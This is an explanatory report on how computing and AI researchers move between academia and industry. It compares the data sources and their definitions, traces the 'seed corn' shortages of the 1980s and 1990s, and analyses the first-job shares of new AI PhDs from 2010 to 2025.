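# Moves of computing and AI researchers between universities and companies: which direction dominates and how it has changed

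## What counts as a move between academia and industry, and who records it?

Most people with doctorates in computing work at universities or companies, and some move between the two. These moves became a public concern in the 2010s, when technology companies built large research groups in artificial intelligence (AI). In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, sold Google a start-up that had grown out of his university laboratory and joined the company with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) treats the sale as an early sign of a wider shift of AI research towards companies.

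That sale involved two kinds of career move. A professor left a university for a company, and two students went to a company without first holding a faculty job. Departments face different problems when professors leave and when their graduates never apply for faculty posts, and the statistics for the two come from different sources.

### The career path

The path starts with the PhD, a research degree that ends in a dissertation. In the United States, computer and information scientists who finished one in 2023 had started graduate school a median of seven years earlier, according to the National Academies committee report *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). Many doctoral students earn a wage from the university, typically for about 20 hours a week of teaching or research assistance, which affects how moves are counted.

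After the degree, some graduates take a postdoctoral post (postdoc), a temporary, full-time research job under a senior academic. Others go straight to a tenure-track post, a professorship that is permanent or can become so after a review. The Computing Research Association (CRA), a North American body that surveys computing departments, describes the ranks in its guide for survey respondents (CRA, 2025). An assistant professor usually works on a conditional contract for five to nine years before the tenure review, spending roughly 40 percent of the time on research, 40 percent on teaching and 20 percent on committees and other service. Associate professors have usually passed the review, and full professors hold the senior rank. Universities also employ researchers and teachers off the tenure track, on renewable fixed terms. All of these people, including postdocs, count as part of academia.

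Companies hire the same graduates as research scientists, who do research and often publish it, and as engineers, who build products and whose role doesn't include publishing. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, note that advertisements for research scientists often list publications as a preferred qualification. A person can take either job straight after the PhD, after a postdoc, or after twenty years as a professor. Some never fully leave the university, and instead take leave, cut their hours or keep a second job.

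### Placements, exits and shares

*First placement* is the sector or job a person enters after the PhD, either at graduation or a stated number of years later, and it is measured across a group of graduates. The *exit rate* is the share of researchers already working in universities who leave for industry in a given period. The *stock* is the number of researchers in a sector at one time, or that sector's share of all researchers. All three can be loosely described as "the share of AI researchers in industry", but they don't necessarily rise or fall together.

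Industry's share of researchers can rise even when the exit rate from universities is zero. Suppose a country has 100 AI researchers, 60 in universities and 40 in companies. Each year ten people finish a PhD; two join universities and eight join companies. Nobody retires or changes sector. After ten years, universities have 80 researchers and companies have 120. Industry's share has risen from 40 to 60 percent, even though universities grew by a third and graduates' preferences stayed the same. The share rose only because new graduates were more likely to work in companies than the existing researchers were.

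Now suppose three university researchers leave for companies each year and three company researchers go the other way. The headcounts after ten years are the same as before, but the exit rate in the first year is 5 percent (3 of 60). Someone with only the headcounts could not tell the two countries apart.

Three more terms are needed to describe moves like these. A *flow* is the number of researchers who change sector during a period, and the *net flow* is the moves one way minus the moves the other way, which is zero here. The *return rate* is the share of people who left academia for industry and are back in academia after a stated time. It is harder to measure than a flow because it requires tracking individuals. A university that hires someone from a company adds to the flow into academia, but the hire is not a return if that person has never held an academic job before.

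The example is realistic. In the US payroll data that Akcigit and colleagues use, the number of AI researchers in universities roughly tripled over two decades while industry's share of the total rose.

### Four kinds of record

No one keeps a register of researchers' careers. The available data come from four sources, which differ in nearly every definition. One is CRA's Taulbee Survey of departments. The other three are datasets that economists and innovation researchers assembled from material collected for other purposes. Akcigit and colleagues link papers to government payroll records, Miserocchi and colleagues use online career profiles, and Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, use the affiliations that authors list on their papers.

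| Record | People in it | Years | Who counts as an AI researcher | What counts as industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department survey (CRA) | New PhDs and full-time faculty in PhD-granting computing units, US and Canada | Yearly since 1974 | New PhDs with an AI specialty, as the department reports it | Companies; government and self-employment are separate |
| Linked payroll records (Akcigit and colleagues) | 42,000 authors with US jobs | 2001–2021 | Anyone whose most frequent publication field is one of seven AI-related fields | Every employer outside higher education |
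| Online profiles (Miserocchi and colleagues) | About 150,000 authors from 89 computing conferences, worldwide | 2000–2023 | No fixed class; AI papers are those from 24 of the conferences | In effect, every job outside academia |
| Affiliations on papers (Jurowetzki and colleagues) | 60,701 authors of AI papers, with at least five years of observation | 2000–2020 | Authors of papers in machine learning, deep learning or reinforcement learning | Institutions whose names do not look academic or governmental |

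CRA sends a questionnaire to departments, schools and colleges of computing every autumn. Its *Taulbee Survey 2025* received responses from 141 of the 226 units invited, 133 in the United States and 8 in Canada. The survey covers computer science, computer engineering and information programmes with substantial technical content, but not electrical engineering.

CRA's survey form, *Taulbee Main Survey 2025* (2025), has separate questions on graduates and on faculty. Departments enter the specialty and current employment of each person who received a PhD between July 2024 and June 2025, and CRA tells them to use "unknown" only as a last resort. Because the survey was open from October 2025 to February 2026, the answers can describe graduates' employment anywhere from about three to nineteen months after the degree. The results chapter, CRA's *Doctoral Programs*, groups the answers into academia,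 industry, government, other or self-employed, and unemployed, and gives percentages of graduates whose outcome is known. For trends, CRA now uses only departments that responded every year from 2020 to 2025, because a change in which departments respond could otherwise look like a change in where graduates go.

In CRA's survey, departments report how many of the previous year's full-time faculty no longer hold that status, and whether the reason was death, retirement, an academic post elsewhere, a non-academic post, a change to part-time work, or something else or unknown. The non-academic category is broader than industry because it would include government jobs. CRA tells departments to leave out postdocs and anyone on temporary leave. Departments also report new faculty, with a column for those who came from industry. The survey therefore has some data on moves in both directions, but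 it gives only yearly totals and doesn't follow individuals, so it can't show what share of those who leave later return.

Surveys of the same graduates can define industry and academia differently. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US federal agency, asks new doctorate holders directly about their plans for the coming year. Under the definitions in its *Glossary*, industry includes self-employment, academia includes community colleges and foreign institutions, and a postdoc can take place inside a company. NCSES would therefore count a graduate who becomes a freelance consultant as working in industry, while CRA would count the same graduate as "other/self-employed".

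Payroll records linked to academic papers can track researchers from job to job even if they stop publishing. Employers in the United States report wages to state unemployment insurance offices, and the Census Bureau combines the reports into a database of jobs and earnings. Akcigit and colleagues linked this database to Microsoft Academic Graph, a large index of academic papers. For each author, they searched for people of the same name living within 50 miles of the author's institution, then looked for one who was on the institution's payroll within two years of the paper's date.

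Each quarter they assign the person to the job that pays most. If the employer is a college, university or professional school, or belongs to a smaller category of business schools and computer and management training, the person is in academia. Anyone else is in industry, including a researcher at a hospital. Their exit rate is then a simple fraction:

exit rate = researchers now working outside academia who worked in it during the previous three quarters ÷ all researchers who worked in academia during the previous three quarters

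These figures count people from their first published paper, whether or not they have a degree. The academics in the denominator therefore include doctoral students who have published and draw a university wage. When such a student graduates and joins a company, the payroll data show an exit, while CRA records a first placement. The payroll exit rate therefore includes these students as well as professors who leave.

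**Online profiles.** Miserocchi and colleagues started with researchers who had published at 89 computing conferences, which in this field often carry more prestige than journals. They matched names and affiliations to profiles from a large professional networking site, supplied by the data company Revelio Labs, and kept people who listed at least one degree and one job. Just over half of these people report a PhD, and the study gives results for that group separately. For each year, the researchers assigned a person to a university while the person was still a student, and afterwards to the main employer on the profile. They counted a move when this assignment changed from one year to the next.

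They measure first placement three years after the degree because new PhDs may still be in temporary postdocs. The shares they report for PhD graduates in academia and industry add up to 100 percent, which leaves no third category for government or nonprofit work. They also count jobs at six "top firms" separately: Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM.

**Affiliations on papers.** Papers list each author's institution, so a different institution from one year to the next suggests a change of employer. Jurowetzki and colleagues collected 786,118 AI papers from Microsoft Academic Graph and assigned each author the institution that appeared on most of their papers each year, which keeps a summer internship or short visit from looking like a change of job. They then used a long list of words typical of universities and government agencies to identify those institutions, and treated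 the rest as industry. This study therefore counts researchers at national laboratories as outside industry, whereas the payroll study would include them in it.

In their career profiles, a "switcher" is someone who started in academia and was later mainly affiliated with industry for at least a year. The profiles do not separate out switchers who later returned to academia, but their yearly counts cover moves in both directions and give a net flow.

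These rules can classify the same career differently. Suppose a woman publishes AI papers from 2011, finishes a PhD at an American university in May 2015, stays on as a postdoc until late 2017, and then joins a software company and stops publishing. Under CRA's current questions, her department would report a first placement in academia but not her later departure, because the faculty count excludes postdocs. Miserocchi and colleagues look three years after the degree, so they would put her first placement in industry. Akcigit and colleagues would count an exit around the start of 2018. Jurowetzki and colleagues would find a university listed on all her papers and classify her as having spent her whole career in academia.

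Sources also differ in how they count people who work in both sectors. Fei-Fei Li, for instance, took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google Cloud. A department that follows CRA's instructions reports no departure in such a case. In payroll data, the same person counts as having moved to industry once the company pays them more than the university does. In publication data, the classification depends on which institution the author names most often.

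### Why "brain drain" is a judgement

The movement towards companies is usually called "brain drain", a phrase borrowed from arguments about skilled people emigrating. It implies that somebody is worse off. Even an accurate count of people who change employers cannot show that, because harm depends on what the movers would otherwise have done and how much one values it. Akcigit and colleagues find that researchers who go to companies publish less and patent more. Whether that is a loss depends on what open papers are worth compared with patents and products. Akcigit and colleagues decline to say what division of AI researchers between the sectors would be best, because they write that this would require a model of how knowledge is produced and how the market is structured.

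The National Academies committee found no quantitative data that directly measure unmet demand for computing PhDs. Based on indirect evidence and expert testimony, it judged that supply was largely keeping up with demand for research faculty at leading universities and for industrial research staff. It judged that supply was falling short at teaching-intensive universities and in national security work. So the departments with the best-known departures may not be the ones that struggle to fill posts.

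Research on specific harms is also mixed. Miserocchi and colleagues cite Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin's finding that students founded fewer start-ups after technology firms hired AI professors away. They also cite a 2024 paper by Yue on how professors who collaborate with industry may continue to produce high-quality research.

Jurowetzki and colleagues use the term "brain drain" carefully, writing of a "perception" of it and calling their net flow consistent with the hypothesis. They worry about who sets the research agenda. Companies may discourage work that conflicts with their commercial interests, and fewer people would then be left to do it in public institutions. The size of the flow matters to that argument but does not settle it, because someone who thought that companies put these researchers to better use could accept every figure and call the movement an efficient transfer of talent.

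## Did companies draw researchers out of computing departments before deep learning?

Computing departments complained about losing people to companies around 1980 and again in the late 1990s, before deep learning, the neural-network method that set off the AI hiring of the 2010s. Both times they called it "eating our seed corn", after the grain a farmer saves to plant the following year. They worried that companies were hiring the people who would have trained the next generation.

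### The alarm of 1979 to 1981

The first warning concerned experimental computer science, in which researchers build and test hardware or software systems. In November 1978 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic research, sponsored a workshop on the subject in Washington. Bell, Galler and colleagues reported the results in *Rejuvenating experimental computer science* (1979), usually called the Feldman–Sutherland report after its editors. Three of its six authors worked for companies: Digital Equipment Corporation, IBM and Bell Telephone Laboratories. The organisers had asked every doctorate-granting computer science department in the country for comments, so the report drew partly on departments' accounts of their troubles.

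The better-known figures date from July 1980, when department heads met at Snowbird, Utah. According to the *ACM president's letter*, published by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), 83 departments in the United States and Canada then granted PhDs in computer science. Fifty-six heads or their representatives attended, and the whole assembly endorsed a report on the "crisis". Eric Roberts, a Stanford computer scientist, quotes the report's main numbers in *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?*. North American universities produced 248 computer science PhDs in 1979. Fewer than 100 of them chose academic careers, although they had more than 650 academic posts to choose from. The number of computer science faculty with PhDs in the United States rose only from 805 in 1975 to 837 in 1979, while undergraduate demand grew by 15 to 20 percent a year.

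Peter Denning, ACM's president, reported in his letter *Eating Our Seed Corn* (1981) that 53 departments had an average of 3.6 open posts each in the 1979–80 hiring season, half of them new and half replacements. They filled an average of 2.5 each.

Those two sets of figures suggest shortages of very different sizes. In the Snowbird figures there seemed to be more than six posts for every new PhD who wanted one, while Denning's departments filled about 70 percent of their openings. The 650 posts probably included many at colleges without PhD programmes. A department can also hire someone who already teaches elsewhere, which passes the vacancy on to another university. The research departments were short of people but weren't shrinking, since on average they hired more people than they had replacement posts to fill.

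Company recruiting could not account for most of the gap either. If all 248 PhD graduates of 1979 had gone into academia, they would have filled less than 40% of the open posts. Universities were producing too few PhDs for the number of undergraduates who wanted to study computing, and companies made the shortage worse.

The evidence that professors were leaving for industry was weaker than the evidence on graduates. Denning inferred an "exodus" to industry because the faculty had grown by much less than the number of new PhDs taking academic posts. Retirements, deaths and moves to colleges outside the survey would also widen this gap, so it doesn't show how many professors left for companies.

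Much of the other evidence was anecdotal. In *Computer Manpower* (1982), Kent Curtis, an NSF official, wrote that the most prominent evidence of a shortage of computer professionals was "the anecdotal evidence which abounds". He also noted that NSF classified a joint department by the first word of its name, so it left the departments of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science at MIT and Berkeley out of its computer science statistics. Purdue University's computer science department was more certain of the PhD shortage. In one of the long-term plans it wrote between 1981 and 1990, it cited the Snowbird report and saw "no need to belabor the details".

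Curtis nevertheless concluded that universities, unlike other employers, faced a real crisis. A company short of programmers could hire a physicist and retrain her, but a university would normally accept only someone with a PhD, and few people in computing had one.

### What happened to teaching in the 1980s

Curtis feared that universities' responses to the shortage would make it worse. An NSF survey of engineering schools found that 80 percent had raised teaching loads and 66 percent were using more graduate assistants or part-time staff. In 35 percent, faculty had less opportunity for research. These changes made professorships less attractive to graduate students, which threatened to reduce the supply of future professors.

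Universities also used teachers from other subjects to teach computer science. According to a 1985 survey by the Conference Board of the Mathematical Sciences, computer science enrolments rose from 107,000 in 1975 to 558,000 in 1985. Mathematics departments taught about half of all computer science classes. Of the 2,231 people with doctorates who taught computer science part-time, 1,369 had their doctorate in mathematics and 181 in computer science.

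Roberts writes that departments began to turn students away from about 1984. Berkeley at one point admitted only students with a perfect grade average to the major. Roberts was then head of computer science at Wellesley College, which made six job offers in 1982–83 before anyone accepted, and which restricted its own major in 1983. He later left for a research laboratory. By 1994 the number of bachelor's degrees in computer science was 42 percent below its peak. Roberts calls this a "capacity collapse", and on his account the teaching failure that people had feared did occur.

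He was well placed to know, but the cause is open to dispute. *Computing the Future* (1992), a National Academies committee report, found no consensus on why degree numbers were falling. Some people the committee heard from thought that personal computers had made the field less mysterious, or that students could now use a computer without majoring in the subject. Others pointed to programming classes in high schools. There is good evidence that enrolment was limited, but it is unclear how much of the 42 percent fall the limits explain.

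Research departments, meanwhile, recovered. Peter Freeman and William Aspray describe the response in a chapter published by CRA. NSF and companies paid for better equipment and doctoral fellowships, and several companies gave fellowships only to students who committed to an academic career. Companies also agreed to limit their recruiting of faculty and graduate students, and universities created new posts. By 1989, 129 computer science departments had 2,550 faculty, 123 more than a year earlier, according to Gries and Marsh (1990) in *The 1988-89 Taulbee survey report*. That one-year increase was almost four times the growth recorded in the United States between 1975 and 1979.

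Freeman and Aspray put PhD output at about 1,000 a year by 1990, four times the 1980 level. Some of that rise probably comes from including computer engineering degrees. The four sources that *Computing the Future* compares give between 531 and 625 computer science doctorates for 1989, still more than double the number at the start of the decade. Department heads met again at Snowbird in 1988, and *The 1988 snowbird report* (Young, Walker and Gries, 1989) referred to "the severe crisis in computing behind us". Companies had not hired away so many researchers that departments could no longer train new ones, but much of the harm from the shortage had fallen on undergraduates.

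By the mid-1990s some people worried instead that there were too many computing PhDs. A report by William Massy and Charles Goldman alleged that universities were producing 50 percent too many, though according to a University of Washington web page, the report had to be reissued because its data were flawed. Andrews's *CRA Taulbee Survey* report on the 1993–94 graduates found that most of them had jobs "despite horror stories and student fears".

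### First jobs of new PhDs, 1985 to 2007

CRA's Taulbee Survey provides consistent data on new PhDs' first jobs from the mid-1980s. Vegso's *CRA Taulbee Trends* tabulates the jobs that computer science and computer engineering PhDs held in the first year after the degree. The percentages exclude the unemployed and the 15 to 20 percent of graduates whose jobs the departments did not know. Government and self-employment make up most of the remainder in each row.

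| Graduating year | Academia (%) | Industry (%) | Outside the US and Canada (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984/85 | 50 | 34 | 10 |
| 1988/89 | 53 | 34 | 9 |
| 1990/91 | 41 | 42 | 13 |
| 1996/97 | 36 | 54 | 5 |
| 2000/01 | 43 | 49 | 4 |
| 2002/03 | 63 | 29 | 4 |
| 2004/05 | 44 | 41 | 12 |
| 2006/07 | 33 | 54 | 10 |

The share of new computing PhDs going into academia rose and fell in cycles. It was below 40 percent in 1979, according to the Snowbird figures. The share was about half in the later 1980s, little more than a third in 1997, nearly two-thirds in 2003 and a third again in 2007. Industry's share was the same in 2006/07 as ten years earlier, so the series shows no sign of a lasting shift towards companies over that decade.

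The apparent trend therefore depends heavily on the starting year. Industry's share almost doubled in the four years from 2003, so anyone who began counting then might have mistaken a recovery for a new trend. Economists now use payroll records that begin in 2001 and career profiles that begin in 2000, both just before industry's low point.

Other surveys roughly agree on the shares of new PhDs entering each sector, but not on when industry overtook academia. In the Taulbee data, this happened in 1990/91. *Seed Corn at the Millennium* (Zweben, 1999) cites NSF figures for new PhDs who planned to work in the United States. The share heading for academia fell from 49 percent in 1994 to 44 percent in 1996, while the share heading for industry rose from 43 to 50 percent.

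### The internet boom and the crash

The seed-corn argument returned in the late 1990s, when internet start-ups were hiring heavily and undergraduates were again crowding into computing. In *The Supply of Information Technology Workers in the United States*, a CRA-commissioned study of the whole computing workforce, Freeman and Aspray (1999) reported "preliminary signs" of a seed-corn problem. Annual PhD output had fallen from 1,074 in 1990–91 to 894 in 1996–97. Only a little over 40 percent of new PhDs were entering academia, even counting postdocs, while faculty advertisements in CRA's newsletter had doubled in two years. Freeman and Aspray also doubted that companies could agree to hold back on hiring as they had in the 1980s, because computing researchers now worked for many more employers.

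Roberts collects several press stories about faculty departures in *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?*, the next part of his history. Thorsten von Eicken was about to leave Cornell for a start-up when he heard that his department had voted to give him tenure, and he left anyway. *The Chronicle of Higher Education* reported in 1999 that Cornell had hired three computer scientists and lost six, and that the University of Washington had recruited four and lost five.

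Stu Zweben, who chaired CRA's surveys committee, checked the worry against the Taulbee data and called the evidence for it "weak". PhD output had dropped from about eight per department in 1994–95 to 6.6 in 1998. Faculty departures for non-academic jobs seemed to be rising, but the numbers were too small for him to issue a warning. CRA's figures for 2000–01 support his view. That year, departments with a total of about 4,700 faculty lost 64 people (1.4 percent) to non-academic jobs and 138 to academic posts elsewhere. Moves to other academic posts hurt a department but don't shrink academia, and a total such as Cornell's six does not separate them from moves to non-academic jobs.

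The shortage was easier to see in hiring, particularly at colleges without doctoral programmes. Roberts cites a 1998 review by Paul Myers and Henry Walker, who found that institutions had filled only about half of their open tenure-track posts in 1997–98. In the early 1990s, about a third of the new PhDs entering academia took jobs outside PhD-granting computing departments. Zweben found that this share had fallen to around 10 percent by the end of the decade, and he called the decline "quite alarming". Most computer science undergraduates studied at institutions without doctoral programmes in the subject.

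Industry's share of new PhDs peaked with the class of 1996/97, three years before the stock market did, and then slipped while the boom was still going. The likeliest reason is that the boom also brought in more students, which gave universities a case for new posts. According to a Grinnell College tabulation of Taulbee counts, scaled up to allow for departments that did not reply, PhD-granting departments hired about 140 new PhDs onto the tenure track in 1996–97 and 240 in 2000–01. Placement figures would not include students who left for a company before finishing a PhD, or who took a company job instead of starting one. Freeman and Aspray thought this was happening. Zweben's data give them some support, because the number of students passing their doctoral qualifying exams was not keeping up with the number who enrolled.

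Technology shares collapsed between March 2000 and October 2002, and more new PhDs went to universities. In the Grinnell tabulation, the number going to industry or self-employment fell from 377 in 2000–01 to 225 two years later, while the number going to academia rose from 326 to 472. Even if every 2002–03 graduate listed as unknown or unemployed had joined a company, academia would still have taken 54 percent of the class. Most of the additional academic jobs were on the tenure track, where estimated hires rose from 240 to 375.

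The crash also ended the pressure on teaching. Roberts believes departments were heading for another round of enrolment limits, but "the industry collapsed first" and students lost interest in the subject. Technology companies were hiring at their old rate again by 2004, but undergraduate numbers did not recover substantially until after 2007. Roberts credits luck with preventing the second collapse in teaching capacity that had been feared.

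Computing doctoral programmes grew after the dot-com crash. The number of students starting a computing PhD rose 31 percent in the autumn of 2001, from 2,062 to 2,702, according to SSTI, an organisation that follows science and technology policy. US universities awarded around 1,000 computing doctorates a year from 1997 to 2003, and almost 2,200 a year by 2008. A National Academies committee attributes the increase partly to the lack of industry jobs after the crash, and also to new research funding and more students from abroad.

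Academia's share of new PhDs fell after 2003, but graduating classes grew, so universities probably took in at least as many new PhDs in 2008 as in 2003. They took in 63 percent of 1,000 graduates in 2003, or 630 people, and a third of 2,200 in 2008, or roughly 730. The comparison is rough because the committee counts a wider range of degrees than the Taulbee Survey does.

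## Where do new computing and AI PhDs take their first jobs?

In 2010 companies hired 76 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, and universities hired 72. The numbers were also close in 2011, at 64 and 63, but in 2022 companies hired 280 and universities 79. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, takes these figures from the Taulbee Survey.

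The AI PhDs here are graduates whose departments named AI as their specialty. They are part of the larger group of computing PhDs covered by the older Taulbee figures, and that group's split between the sectors had swung widely since the 1980s. This series begins in 2010 with an even split, which isn't necessarily the normal state of the field.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share of the three (%) |
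|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49 |
| 2011 | 64 | 63 | 7 | 48 |
| 2012 | 101 | 47 | 6 | 66 |
| 2013 | 74 | 51 | 7 | 56 |
| 2014 | 85 | 43 | 8 | 63 |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 63 |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 4 | 67 |
| 2017 | 116 | 60 | 2 | 65 |
| 2018 | 162 | 73 | 3 | 68 |
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 72 |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70 |
| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 2 | 69 |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77 |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72 |
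| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65 |

Between 2010 and 2022, the yearly total of new AI PhDs rose by 208, and the number going to industry rose by 204. The number going to universities fell from 72 in 2010 to 42 in 2015, then recovered to 73 by 2018. In 2022, universities hired about as many new AI PhDs as in 2010, although the total had more than doubled.

Much of the change in shares came early. In 2012, before Google bought Geoffrey Hinton's start-up, industry's share jumped from 48 to 66 percent. It then fell back to 56 percent. Classes were small in those years, and the jump meant that 37 more people took company jobs.

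The counts also depend on which departments answered the survey. The total rose by 63 percent between 2015 and 2016, more than graduating classes normally grow in a year, so a change in which departments replied or how they labelled specialties probably explains some of the increase. CRA heard from 176 of 314 departments about the 2022–23 graduates (Hazenbush, 2024, *Taulbee Survey Shows Record Number of Graduates and Strong Enrollment*). The table therefore undercounts AI PhDs in every year. The shares are safer to compare than the counts, provided the departments that reply send their graduates to much the same places as those that don't.

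### How far industry's share fell after 2022

The percentages in the table exclude graduates who are self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation, because Stanford HAI omits them from its counts by sector. Stanford HAI also publishes each sector's share of all reported outcomes, with these graduates included in the total. Industry's share is lower by that measure and fell by less.

| Denominator | 2022 | 2024 | Fall in industry's share |
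|---|---|---|---|
| Academia, government and industry | 280 of 362 (77.3%) | 288 of 442 (65.2%) | 12 points |
| All reported outcomes | 280 of about 396 (70.7%) | 288 of about 459 (62.75%) | 8 points |

The totals of 396 and 459 come from dividing the industry counts by the published shares. They imply that about 34 graduates were in the omitted categories in 2022 and 17 in 2024. Leaving these people out raises industry's share by almost seven points in 2022 but by less than three in 2024, which makes the fall between the two years look about 50% larger.

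Mixing the two denominators distorts the change between years. Comparing 77 percent for 2022 with 62.75 percent for 2024 gives a fall of more than 14 points, while comparing 70.7 percent with 65 percent gives a fall of less than 6. The share of all reported outcomes better measures how many new AI PhDs go to companies, although it too excludes graduates whose jobs their departments didn't know.

Either way, the fall is probably too large to be chance. If every graduate chose independently and the underlying odds stayed the same, the share would typically differ by about three points between two classes of this size.

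Stanford HAI misdescribes this change in the chapter's highlights and on the web page for *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), writing that the number of new AI PhDs rose 22 percent from 2022 to 2024 "but the share going to industry has stayed flat". The number going to industry stayed nearly flat, rising from 280 to 288, but the share fell with either denominator. The body of the same chapter gives the fall as 77 to 65 percent.

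The number of graduates entering academia has nearly doubled since 2022, from 79 to 145, but academia's share of graduates entering the three sectors rose by about half, from 22 to 33 percent. Stanford HAI mistakenly writes that the share nearly doubled. Of the 80 additional graduates, 66 went to universities, 8 to companies and 6 to government, so the highlight is also wrong that universities took "all of the growth". Like the 77 percent figure, the 22 percent growth figure leaves out graduates with other reported outcomes, since it compares only the 362 and 442 who entered the three sectors. With all reported outcomes included, the growth was about 16 percent.

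There is still a real change after these corrections. Companies hired nearly all of the increase in new AI PhDs between 2010 and 2022, while universities hired most of the increase over the next two years.

### Was 2024 a turn or a dip?

The Computing Research Association has figures for one more year, though they cover all new computing PhDs, not AI PhDs separately. Its trend series covers doctorates awarded in the United States by the 63 departments and schools that replied every year from 2020. Among graduates with known outcomes, industry's share fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 60.0 percent in 2023 and 54.8 percent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 percent in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1 percent in 2024 to 33.1 percent in 2025.

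CRA's summary correctly reports that industry's share grew from 60.4 percent in 2020 to 61.4 percent in 2025, but it leaves out the years between, when the share fell by more than eight points and then mostly recovered.

The 63 units are larger on average than the others that answer the survey. This doesn't seem to have distorted the latest figure, because industry's share among all American respondents in 2025 was 61.7 percent (935 of 1,515 graduates with known outcomes). In Canada it was 62.2 percent, though of only 74 people.

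The federal survey of the graduates themselves confirms that the share going to industry had fallen by 2024. NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans* shows that 63.0 percent of 2024 graduates with a definite job other than a postdoc were going to industry. NCSES's earlier tables put the share at 71.0 percent in 2022 and 69.5 percent in 2023. More than 90 percent of graduates have consistently answered the survey, according to the National Academies committee.

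| Year of PhD | AI PhDs, share of three sectors (Stanford HAI) | All computing PhDs, share of known outcomes (CRA, 63 units) | All computing PhDs with definite jobs, postdocs excluded (NCSES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 69.9 | 60.4 | |
| 2022 | 77.3 | 63.1 | 71.0 |
| 2023 | 71.6 | 60.0 | 69.5 |
| 2024 | 65.2 | 54.8 | 63.0 |
| 2025 | | 61.4 | |

*Industry's share of new PhDs, in percent. Blank cells are years for which no comparable figure is given here.*

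For computing as a whole, 2024 looks like a temporary dip in the share of new PhDs going to companies. The number going to universities fell less in 2025 than their share suggests, because the 63 units awarded 16 percent more computer science doctorates than in 2024. If the units knew the outcomes of about the same proportion of graduates in both years, universities took only slightly fewer new PhDs in 2025, while companies took nearly a third more. Two years earlier, the extra graduates had gone mainly to universities.

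It is harder to tell whether AI PhDs also swung back toward industry in 2025. Up to 2024, they had moved in step with the rest of the field. Industry jobs made up 70.7 percent of all reported outcomes for AI PhDs in 2022, compared with 63.1 percent for all computing PhDs. In 2024 the figures were 62.75 and 54.8 percent, so the gap was about eight points in both years. If it stayed the same in 2025, companies took nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs that year, which would reverse almost all of the fall since 2022.

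That is an extrapolation from two years, and the figures for all of computing are consistent with a different result. Hazenbush reports that a little over a quarter of new computing PhDs in 2022–23 were in AI and machine learning. If AI's share was still about a quarter in 2025, the 6.6-point rise in industry's overall share that year could have come entirely from a rise of about nine points among graduates in other areas of computing.

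The shift towards universities happened across science and engineering, not just in AI or computing. Academic employers took 25.3 percent of new science and engineering PhDs with definite jobs in NCSES's 2022 figures and 32.1 percent in its 2024 figures. In computing, the share rose from 20.9 to 30.3 percent. The rise was larger in computing, at about nine points compared with seven, but changes at AI companies and in AI departments alone would not explain most of it.

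Starting in 2022 also makes the fall look steeper. Hazenbush reports that only 25.8 percent of 2021–22 computing PhD graduates took academic jobs in North America, a record low for the Taulbee Survey, while 62.5 percent went to North American industry, a near-record high. The next year, the shares were 30.6 and 57.5 percent. These figures differ from CRA's newer series partly because they count only jobs in North America and include every department that replied. The National Academies committee cautions against drawing strong conclusions from computing PhDs' employment in 2021–2023 because the pandemic had disrupted hiring in both sectors.

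The AI series looks less dramatic if 2022 is treated as an exceptional year. Among new AI PhDs who took jobs in the three sectors, industry's share was 70 percent in 2020, 69 percent in 2021 and 65 percent in 2024. By 2024 it was back to about its level in 2012, 2016 and 2017, still well above the even split of 2010. A temporary dip seems the likelier reading for AI PhDs too, but their 2025 figures are needed to settle it.

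### Postdocs and tenure-track posts

Stanford HAI doesn't separate postdocs from tenure-track posts among the 145 graduates who entered academia in 2024, and CRA's recent series also combines them. NCSES does separate them, but only for computing as a whole. Some of its percentages cover only people with jobs, and others only people with academic jobs. Multiplying these percentages together gives each group's share of all graduates who reported their plans.

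| Plan at graduation | 2022 (%) | 2023 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job in industry | 44.5 | 43.1 | 35.6 |
| Tenure-track post | 8.4 | 8.6 | 10.5 |
| Other academic job | 4.7 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Postdoc | 16.4 | 16.0 | 19.6 |
| Still looking for work or further study | 18.6 | 20.2 | 22.0 |

*The remainder had jobs in government, nonprofit organisations or elsewhere, or had other plans. "Other academic job" includes a few whose tenure status NCSES does not know.*

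Postdocs account for a little under half of the growth in academic placements over these two years. The number of graduates who reported their plans rose from 1,977 to 2,256. About 118 more went to postdocs, 71 more to tenure-track posts, and 56 more to other academic jobs. Tenure-track hiring grew slightly more than postdocs in percentage terms, but in 2024 about one new computing PhD in ten had a tenure-track post lined up, and twice as many had a postdoc.

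The number going to industry fell over the same period, from about 880 to about 800, but in the AI Index it rose slightly. The two sources cover different graduates and differ in timing. NCSES collects its answers as students approach graduation, when about a fifth are still looking, whereas the departments CRA surveys report months after graduation.

This difference in timing affects the comparison between sectors. In the NCSES survey, 36.7 percent of 2024 graduates reported going into academia and 35.6 percent into industry, if postdocs count as academia, as CRA counts them. CRA's figures for the same year put 40.1 percent in academia and 54.8 percent in industry. Graduates who found company jobs after answering the federal survey would account for some of the difference between the two sources. The NCSES academic share also includes postdocs at companies and government laboratories, so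 it somewhat overstates how many graduates were going to universities.

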